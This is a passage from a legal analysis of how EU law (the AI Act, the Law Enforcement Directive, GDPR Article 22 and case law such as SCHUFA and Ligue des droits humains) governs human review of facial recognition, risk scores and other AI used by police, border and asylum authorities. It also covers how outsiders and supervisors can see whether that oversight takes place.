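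A separate sentence of Article 26(10) contains the human check and also covers initial identification. Law enforcement authorities may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output" of the system. Police therefore could not lawfully arrest the man with the old theft conviction just because the software returned his name. They could perhaps still visit him to ask questions, since a visit may not count as a decision with a legal effect.

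The meaning of "solely" is unclear. On a lenient reading, an officer who compares the two pictures and agrees with the software has added a human judgment, so the decision no longer rests on the output alone. On a strict reading, police need some other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a failed alibi. The strict reading would protect the man better than a second reviewer could, because both reviewers would see the same misleading resemblance. But the lenient reading, which requires only one officer, fits the wording just as well.

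### Live identification by police

Article 5 is much stricter about *when* police may use facial recognition. It bans live identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except for three purposes: finding missing people and certain victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating or identifying suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

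Even then, national law must allow the use, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the court or authority may authorise the use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate. It must also consider the period, area and people covered.

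The search for the man who threatened the railway station would meet these conditions, but a camera search for everyone with an unpaid fine would not. As with recorded footage, the authorising body approves the operation but does not check the alerts that follow.

Article 5(3) also bans adverse legal decisions based solely on the output, and the European Commission's *Recital 35* repeats the ban. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article by the Czech legal service Dostupný advokát, reports that at least one court has relied on that recital. The ban has the same weakness as the one in Article 26(10), because a single officer looking at the alert may be enough to satisfy it.

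Neither of the Act's explicit bans on purely automated decisions applies when police use live cameras at passport control to look for wanted criminals. Article 5 covers live cameras only in publicly accessible spaces, and Recital 19 says that these do not include border control. Article 26(10) covers only identification that is not live.

### Police decisions under data protection law

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive fills part of this gap. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The rule covers the score for the detained young suspect, and live cameras at passport control when police use them against crime. Because it extends to significant effects, it could apply to several hours of questioning that end without an arrest.

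But Article 11 lets EU or national law authorise a fully automated decision if the law includes safeguards, at minimum a right to obtain human intervention from the authority. A person who has to ask for this intervention gets it only after the decision, and only if they know that a system was involved. The bans in Articles 5 and 26(10) of the AI Act are stricter because they contain no such exception. Where they apply, a national law could not authorise police to arrest people based on a face match alone.

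The directive requires suitable safeguards for decisions based on biometric data (Article 11(2)), but it does not specify how many people must look at a match. Police follow the national laws that implement the directive, and these can differ.

### Border decisions and the GDPR

Border and migration authorities often come under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about air passengers' data, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) explained that the Law Enforcement Directive applies when an authority responsible for fighting crime processes data for that purpose. Border control and measures against irregular migration fall under the GDPR. If an authority processes passenger data for both purposes at once, the GDPR still applies. By the same reasoning, the GDPR should apply to a camera system used to find both wanted criminals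 and people under entry bans.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A border authority would need a law that authorises such decisions. Radtke, in a chapter of Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), points out that the article's express right to human intervention covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" instead. These would probably include human review, but Article 22 is less explicit about this than Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

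Under Article 22(4) of the GDPR, an authority may base an automated decision on biometric data, such as a face match at the border, without consent only if a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest and protects the person's rights. However, Article 23 lets countries pass laws that restrict the rights in Article 22, within limits, for purposes such as public security.

### When a score counts as the decision

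An authority might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA had supplied a score for how likely a woman was to repay her debts, but a lender had made the decision to refuse her a loan.

The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, the Court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that people would otherwise lose protection, including the right to learn about the logic behind an automated decision.

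If caseworkers in the asylum office reject nearly every applicant whose birth certificate gets a low score, a court could treat the score as the decision. Article 22 could then apply to the tool even though caseworkers sign the rejections. SCHUFA could therefore help the applicant whose certificate scored 22.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Its wording concerns credit scores that one organisation passes to another, whereas the asylum office uses its own tool. Legal scholars also describe the threshold differently. De Cooman reads the ruling as covering a lender that relies exclusively or almost exclusively on the score, which sounds narrower than drawing "strongly" on it. *When is a decision automated*, which uses migration and asylum as its case study, shows why the threshold matters. Some tools identify asylum seekers who have no valid documents, while others only give officials relevant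 information.

A high acceptance rate would not show whether the reviewers had properly checked the system's output, because the system may simply be accurate. A court would have to find out what the reviewers did before they agreed. The EU's data protection authorities took this approach in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

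Once a person has real influence over a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the loop, a different role from the overseer in Article 14 of the AI Act. Radtke's chapter similarly contrasts the GDPR, which lets people reject a machine's decision and get a human one, with the AI Act, which accepts the machine's involvement and tries to improve the process. An officer who honestly studies a face match and gets it wrong has probably satisfied Article 22, so that article cannot replace a rule meant to catch reviewers' mistakes.

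### Rulings and proposals since 2025

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a woman could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Such an explanation may help people contest automated decisions, but the ruling does not require a second reviewer.

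A French case could clarify how Article 22 applies to the first stage of a decision. Civil society groups have asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the family benefits agency from using an algorithm that scores recipients by risk. The agency uses the scores to choose whose claims its staff will investigate. The application published by Amnesty International (2024) includes a claim under Article 22. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. If the court treated the choice of whom to investigate as an automated decision, a traveller whom a camera singles out for questioning could make a similar argument.

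Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026) also criticised the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

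The proposal would matter more to banks than to border authorities. One of its main changes would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, but border authorities don't have contracts with travellers. The package does not cover the Law Enforcement Directive.

The Council of the European Union has been more cautious than the Commission. Its Presidency circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) in March, EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. Negotiations continued, and the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) contains a revised text dated 21 May.

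### Air passenger records

The most detailed rules on human review come from *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about the PNR Directive. The directive requires airlines to send passenger name records (PNR), the data they hold about bookings, to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares these records with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review each match before the unit passes it on.

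When staff individually reviewed the passengers the software flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found that it had been wrong about at least five out of six. The CJEU took this figure from a Commission working document.

This figure suggests that reviewers can discard most of a system's matches when errors are common and they have other information to check. That is more encouraging than the face-matching experiments, in which people had only two pictures and often followed a wrong verdict. But the figure is not an error rate for facial recognition, because the software worked with unverified booking data. It also covers only the matches that reviewers rejected, so it leaves out any wrong ones they accepted.

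The Court upheld the directive, but held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human verification working properly. It therefore set out what the review must involve:

- Reviewers need clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
- They must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones.
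- The unit must document the review so that others can verify its lawfulness.
- It may not pass on a match that leaves no reasonable suspicion after the review.

The police or other authority that receives a match may not base a decision that seriously affects the person on the automated result alone. Where appropriate, it must prefer the human reviewer's conclusion to the software's. It must also make sure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful. Two bodies therefore deal with a match before anyone acts on it, the closest these laws come to a two-person check. But the second body does not have to repeat the comparison, and it knows what the first one concluded.

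The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, it is hard for a reviewer to check the result or for the passenger to challenge it in court. This concern is stronger for risk scores than for face matches.

Another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court did not say in its ruling how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. It adds that the ruling seems to require authorities to notify people after a verified match, which most national laws did not expressly provide for.

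The ruling binds authorities that use passenger records. The Court derived much of it from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a lawyer could use the same reasoning against a law that lifts the two-person check. If a camera system produces many false matches, its suitability also depends on human verification. This is a good argument for requiring at least one proper review, but a weaker argument for requiring two.

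### Travel authorisations

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is for visitors who do not need a visa. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, they apply online before they travel, and software compares their details with security and migration databases and with risk indicators. The EU planned to start the system in the last quarter of 2026.

If the software finds nothing, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it reports a hit, a central unit at the EU's border agency, Frontex, has 12 hours to check whether the hit concerns the applicant. If it does, or if doubts remain, the file goes to a national unit for manual processing. That unit must assess the individual case and may never refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator.

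At least two people will therefore often handle a file before a refusal. The first checks whether the system has found the right person, and the second, in the national unit, assesses whether that person poses a risk. But if an alert shows that the applicant's passport is stolen or that the applicant is under an entry ban, the national unit must refuse, so the applicant depends heavily on the first official having identified them correctly.

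ETIAS sends only the applications that its automated check flags to a human, which saves staff time while ensuring that a machine alone does not refuse anyone. Face matching at a border works in a similar way, but the ETIAS rules do not cover its alerts because ETIAS applicants do not submit a photograph.

### A face match at a border without the two-person check

Suppose that in 2028 a country has lifted the two-person check for border control. Live cameras at an airport's passport control compare travellers with pictures of people under entry bans, and the system flags a woman. The only officer on duty glances at the two pictures, thinks they look alike, and wants to refuse her entry.

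| Rule | Does it apply? | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(1) to (4) and 26(2) | Yes | A system that the officer can understand and overrule, and an officer with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | National law has lifted the two-person check | No second reviewer |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No, since border control is not a publicly accessible space | Nothing |
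| AI Act, Article 26(10) | No, since the cameras are live | Nothing |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No, since the purpose is border control | Nothing |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the refusal rests solely on the match | A real human decision, unless a law authorises an automated one with safeguards |
| PNR Directive and ETIAS | No, since the match comes from a camera | Nothing |
| Schengen Borders Code, Article 14 | Yes, if she is a non-EU citizen whom the officer refuses entry | A reasoned decision by an authorised body, and a right to appeal |

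The GDPR is the most important law here. The European Commission's *Recital 39* confirms that existing data protection law still governs this kind of biometric processing. If the officer only repeats what the screen shows, the refusal is arguably an automated decision, which would be unlawful unless a law authorises it. One person is enough if the officer studies the faces and is free to reject the match.

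The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks, also requires an official to decide whether to refuse entry after a match. The decision must state its precise reasons, so the officer must write more than "the system found a match". The woman can appeal, but the appeal does not suspend the refusal, so she may be on a flight home before anyone looks at the pictures again.

The exemption matters even more before the refusal. If the two-person check applied, a second person would have to confirm the match before the officer could take her out of the queue because of it. Without the check, Article 22 protects her only once the consequences are legal or similarly significant. A night in a holding room almost certainly meets that threshold and a ten-minute wait almost certainly doesn't, but a search of her luggage and an hour of questions would be harder to classify.

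If the officer makes an honest mistake, the authority may not have broken the AI Act. Radtke argues that the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not guarantee flawless oversight. If the authority chose a suitable officer and organised the oversight properly, it would not be liable under the Act for the officer's error. The woman would then have to rely on her appeal or on national law.

If the cameras are used to find wanted criminals and police arrest her, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies, so police may not base the arrest on the match alone unless a law authorises them to and provides safeguards. The explicit ban in Article 5 of the AI Act still doesn't apply because she is at passport control, and the one in Article 26(10) still doesn't apply because the cameras are live. She would have more protection if police instead found her by searching recorded footage from the same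 hall, because Article 26(10) would then forbid them to arrest her solely on the basis of the match.

None of these laws requires a second person to review her case. But she is at the desk with her passport, and if the entry ban is stored with fingerprints, the officer can compare them with hers. A mismatch would expose the error more reliably than a colleague looking at the same two faces. If a surveillance tower identifies someone in a forest near a land border, nobody can check their fingerprints until a patrol has stopped them.

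## Whether outsiders can see that oversight takes place

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether the police force in the burglary example has two officers check each face match. The system's log must record who verified a result, but the AI Act gives the journalist no right to see it. The EU's public register of high-risk systems won't show that the force uses facial recognition, either. A man whom the system wrongly matched can demand a little more information, and the national supervisor can demand far more. Outside control of police and migration AI therefore depends mostly on that supervisor.

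### The non-public part of the database

Providers must enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register there as users and select the system they plan to use. Most entries are public, but systems for police, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section. According to Statewatch, only the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and national supervisors can open that section.

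The Council first wanted to exempt high-risk AI systems used by police and migration authorities from registration altogether. Under the compromise, only supervisors, not the public, learn that a system exists. Statewatch attributes this secrecy to lobbying by the European Clearing Board. If so, the lobbying only partly succeeded, since the final law still requires registration.

The secure entries also contain less information. A provider need not describe the data its system uses or how the system works. It also does not have to upload the instructions for use, as providers in other fields must. The instructions set out the oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, so even a supervisor who opens the entry has to ask for the instructions separately.

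A journalist or defence lawyer could use a public entry to find out which force to ask and about which product, though the entry would not prove that officers check matches properly. Statewatch accepts that police may keep the details of particular investigations secret, but thinks the public should know what methods they have. That seems right for an ordinary face search system, but less so for a tool that works only while criminals are unaware of it. Article 49, which creates the secure section, governs only the EU database, so a country could probably require its own police to publish a list of their systems.

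The Omnibus removed two items, including a summary of the provider's reasons, from the entries for listed systems that their providers declare not to be high-risk. Entries for police and migration tools never had to include that summary. The supervisor has to request a company's own assessment to find out why the company considers its asylum software merely preparatory.

Police can also help test unfinished systems on members of the public. According to Statewatch, they don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, and the test's entry in the database is secret too. The Act requires that the test have no negative effect on the people involved and that staff be able to disregard its results. Those people may never learn of the test, so they can hardly complain if an officer acts on a result.

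Live facial recognition by police is slightly more visible. National authorities must report each year on the authorisations granted and refused, and the Commission must publish a report based on these figures, without sensitive operational data. The public will therefore learn something about how often courts approved live cameras, but not how many false alerts reviewers caught.

### Impact assessments

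Article 27 requires a police force or asylum office to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how the authority will carry out human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. This assessment is likely to reveal more about oversight than any other document the Act requires from a deployer. A good assessment of the burglary search would describe who reviews matches, how much time they have and what happens when they disagree.

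The authority must send the result of its assessment to its supervisor, but the Act does not require the supervisor to approve it. Unlike other public authorities, police and migration authorities do not put a summary of their findings in the public database. The quality of the assessments may also vary, since Statewatch cites an analysis of ten that found sharp differences in length and completeness.

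The 2026 amendments make the assessment easier to write. The agreed text, which the Council of the EU sent to Parliament in May, lets a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it instead of repeating the work. This is sensible, but anyone who obtains the new assessment may also need the data protection one to understand it. The Commission's AI Office must also develop a questionnaire for deployers. Supervisors could compare authorities if it covers how many cases each reviewer handles and how often reviewers reject an output, but if it covers only staff training, it will have the same weakness as a checklist.

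### Self-assessment and the emergency route

For most police and migration systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells a document tool to an asylum office therefore judges for itself whether the tool's interface lets caseworkers oversee the scores.

Facial recognition gets more scrutiny. A provider may assess its own remote identification system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must examine the system. If the European standard on human oversight is still missing when the rules start to apply, one benefit of the delay will be that more of these systems go to an outside assessor. For police, immigration and asylum authorities, that assessor is the national supervisor. It will know the product well but may be reluctant to find fault later with a design it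 approved.

Article 46 lets the supervisor authorise a system before this assessment is complete, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, it also lets police start using a system before the supervisor has authorised it. If the supervisor then refuses, police must stop using the system and discard the results.

Suppose police install a new camera system on the evening of the threat against the railway station. It flags an innocent passenger, and officers detain him. If the supervisor refuses authorisation the next morning, the force can delete the match, but the passenger will already have spent the night in a cell. The supervisor may grant authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The supervisor will find that hard to judge overnight and may have to rely on the provider's paperwork.

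The supervisor must report its authorisations to the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. Statewatch points out that individuals and organisations cannot object. An authority that uses the derogation is also exempt from sending its impact assessment to the supervisor, and the Act does not specify whether it must do so afterwards.

A face search could plausibly help to find an abducted child, so Statewatch goes too far in doubting that any existing AI system can deal with such emergencies. But police could usually run that search on a system that had already passed its assessment, so they should rarely need Article 46.

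### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of authority uses them. A police force can therefore benefit from the exclusion when it uses a system exclusively for national security, but an intelligence service cannot rely on it when helping to investigate burglaries.

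The exclusion is far broader than the two-person exemption. Where the exclusion applies, the authority has no duties under Articles 14 and 26, does not register the system and has no supervisor under the AI Act. National law may still require some or all of these safeguards.

Critics fear that governments will stretch the term "national security". Statewatch quotes a group of journalists who warned that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance against climate or political protests. The word "exclusively" makes this harder, because a force that uses the same cameras to look for thieves would struggle to claim that the system serves only national security. However, the exclusion applies "in so far as" a system serves that purpose, so a government might try to treat surveillance of the protest separately from the force's other uses of the cameras.

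The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the Court held that governments that require telecoms companies to hand over data cannot avoid EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. Governments can answer that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court also distinguished between duties that a state imposes on companies and measures it carries out itself. Vogiatzoglou's objection therefore seems stronger when a company has to run the system for the state than when a security service runs its own.

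Statewatch expects the question to reach the Court, but the Act does not require an authority to announce that it has relied on the exclusion, so somebody first has to discover it.

Another exclusion covers foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police, if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Statewatch gives the example of INSIGHT, an analysis platform Interpol is developing, which is eventually meant to match faces. European police could send Interpol a picture and receive a match from a system that does not have to comply with Article 14. The Act does not explain what adequate safeguards are or who judges them.

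### Who supervises these authorities

The market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). For police and migration AI, Article 74(8) says a country may choose as this authority only a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive (Future of Life Institute, *Article 74*).

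Those conditions require complete independence, including freedom from outside instructions, and adequate staff and money. They allow a government to appoint the supervisor's members. The German government's final say over who leads the Bundesnetzagentur, which Sombetzki criticised, therefore does not by itself disqualify the agency. A power to instruct it in individual cases would be a much more serious problem.

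Under Article 74, providers must give the supervisor full access to their documentation and the data used to train and test a system. The supervisor can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. For checking human oversight, the staff's working records will usually be more useful than the code. An inspector at the asylum office could learn a great deal by comparing how often each caseworker rejects a score and how long each one looks at the document.

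Several rules make supervision harder. If a police force or migration office built its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only supervisory staff with the right security clearance may see it. Supervisors must also consult the authority that uses a system before sharing information about it with other countries or the Commission, and they may not share sensitive operational data. The duty to consult does not give the police a veto, although Statewatch sees it as a way for them to restrict supervision. The greater risk is that a supervisor in one country never learns of a fault that another supervisor has already found in the same product.

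Each country also decides how far its supervisor may fine public authorities, so some police forces may face only orders to correct a problem. Supervisors may also be underfunded. Statewatch cites a 2021 EDPB study in which 80 per cent of national data protection authorities lacked the funds for their existing work.

The EDPS supervises the EU's own agencies and, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, can fine them under certain conditions. Its experience with Europol, the EU's police agency, shows the limits of an independent supervisor. In early 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data the agency had kept too long without establishing whether it was allowed to analyse them. Parliament and the Council then changed the law so that Europol could continue processing such data. The EDPS challenged the change in court, but the court found the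 case inadmissible. An appeal was pending when Statewatch reported on the case in 2025.

Equality bodies, ombudsmen and similar institutions can also ask for documents created under the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, in the version on EUR-Lex, they make these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and get the documents from the police or the provider if necessary. But they keep any power to ask directly under other laws. An equality body that suspects caseworkers of correcting low scores for some nationalities but not others will therefore often depend on how quickly the authority acts.

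### How far countries have appointed supervisors

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their market surveillance authorities, and the Commission can start infringement proceedings against those that missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Twelve had designated them only in part or had only proposed to, and six had appointed neither. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies.

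*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different impression. It reports that member states complied and that the Commission's first list contains about 2,000 authorities. The two counts measure different things, since the Commission's list can include regulators for dozens of kinds of products. Neither shows how many countries have an independent supervisor for police and migration AI.

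Denmark and Malta each designated their data protection authority as one of their market surveillance authorities, so both have a body that could lawfully supervise the police. Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development. If that appointment covers police and migration systems, it is hard to reconcile with Article 74(8), because a minister is not independent of the government. As of June 2026, both chambers of Germany's parliament had yet to pass the bill that would give the task to the Bundesnetzagentur.

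### What an affected person can obtain

To see whether oversight takes place, a person first has to know that an authority used AI. Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. For police, however, the Law Enforcement Directive lets national law delay, restrict or omit this information, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer made using the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly seriously, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

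The woman whom the airport cameras wrongly matched with someone under an entry ban could ask for such an explanation if the officer refused her entry. "The system found a match and an officer confirmed it" would tell her very little. A meaningful explanation should at least include whether the officer compared the faces before deciding and what other evidence there was. But Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the log, the reviewer's name or the system's error rate. The limits that Statewatch criticises could also leave her with no explanation, especially if she has to ask from abroad.

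Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person affected, so an organisation could complain that a police force never uses a second reviewer. This is probably the best route for outsiders, because the authority can obtain evidence they cannot get themselves. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The complainant has no right under the Act to a decision or to be told what the authority found.

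Data protection law offers another route. If police refuse to tell a man what data they hold about him, he can ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf under Article 17 of the Law Enforcement Directive. The authority may tell him only that it has carried out the necessary checks. He would then know that someone independent had looked at his case, even if he never learned whether a camera had identified him.

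### When existing systems must comply

Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for years after December 2027. The table follows Article 111 as the Omnibus amended it. The dates match the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and the third row uses the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
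|---|---|
| A police or migration system of a model first sold or put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| A model for public authorities that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI components of the EU's large migration, police and justice databases that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

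The cut-off for existing models was originally 2 August 2026, the date in Statewatch's report. The Omnibus moved it, along with the rest of the high-risk rules, but kept the 2030 deadlines.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the grace period covers a type and model, not just the copies already in use. A police force could buy a face search program in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the model was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. Until then, Article 14(5) would not apply to the program, so the force would not need a national law to be exempt from the two-person check. The ban in Article 26(10) on decisions based solely on a search of recorded footage would not apply either. Data protection law and the bans in Article 5 would still apply.

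The large databases include the Visa Information System, ETIAS, and the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts. Article 111 expressly keeps the Act's bans in force during the databases' grace period, although Statewatch calls that period a total exemption. ETIAS's own rules on human review also apply.

The Omnibus delayed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and contain Articles 14, 26 and 27. It did not delay registration, Article 46, or the rights to complain and to an explanation, which also make oversight visible. But most of these provisions depend on the high-risk classification, so they will probably have little effect on police AI before December 2027.

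### National plans for police facial recognition

Several governments were working on facial recognition laws when Statewatch finished its report in February 2025. Denmark and Sweden wanted to let police compare photos and videos with databases. Sweden and the Czech Republic planned legislation on live identification, with a Czech proposal concerning airports. The German government wanted to let police use facial recognition to search publicly available material online, and the Commission reportedly warned that this would be illegal.

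Statewatch describes these plans as new powers to search for people and does not discuss how many officers would have to confirm a match. A law giving police a new system of this kind could still require a second reviewer, or it could include a single clause that uses the exemption to drop that requirement.

Ireland opted out of some of the Act's rules on police cooperation. According to Statewatch, these include the bans on certain risk assessments, live identification and biometric categorisation. Statewatch does not list Article 14, so Irish police would still need a law exempting them from the two-person check.

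### Two systems in practice

In October 2023 Europol asked the EDPS for advice on a new facial recognition system based on NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. Europol wanted the system because its partners were sending more requests. NeoFace Watch can scan live video, but Europol uses it on images and recordings that others send in.

Statewatch obtained the EDPS's reply, with large parts blacked out. Europol had named three purposes for the system but had assessed the effects of only one. The EDPS asked how accurate the system was for children under 12, told Europol to specify whose faces it would search, and recommended a pilot project first. The public does not know whether Europol followed this advice.

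Outsiders can learn little more from Europol's internal rules about how its staff oversee its AI. Its 2021 policy on machine learning in police analysis contains provisions on human intervention, but Europol released it only after Statewatch asked, and censored substantial parts. The EDPS can demand the whole text, but a defence lawyer whose client Europol had helped to identify might have only the censored version.

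The second system, CELIA, is still in development. The EU Agency for Asylum announced it in 2023, and it is meant to indicate an asylum applicant's country of origin from the way they speak. The Dutch authorities are running the first phase from 2024 to 2027, which covers only Arabic dialects. Under the plan, software does the first analysis, followed by human language specialists.

This order could weaken oversight. The legal scholar Cecilia Manzotti, whom Statewatch cites, warns that the result could help send people from certain countries into a faster border procedure with fewer safeguards. If a specialist listens to the recording only after that, the applicant may already have lost time and legal protection. Since the two-person check does not cover such tools, the applicant depends on the general duties in Articles 14 and 26.

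It is also unclear who would owe those duties. The agency has asked whether it would count as the deployer if it offered countries another developer's tool through a central platform. The EDPS supervises use of the tool if the agency is the deployer, while each country's own supervisor does so if the national asylum offices are. An applicant who wanted to complain that nobody had checked the software's result would first have to find out which supervisor was responsible.
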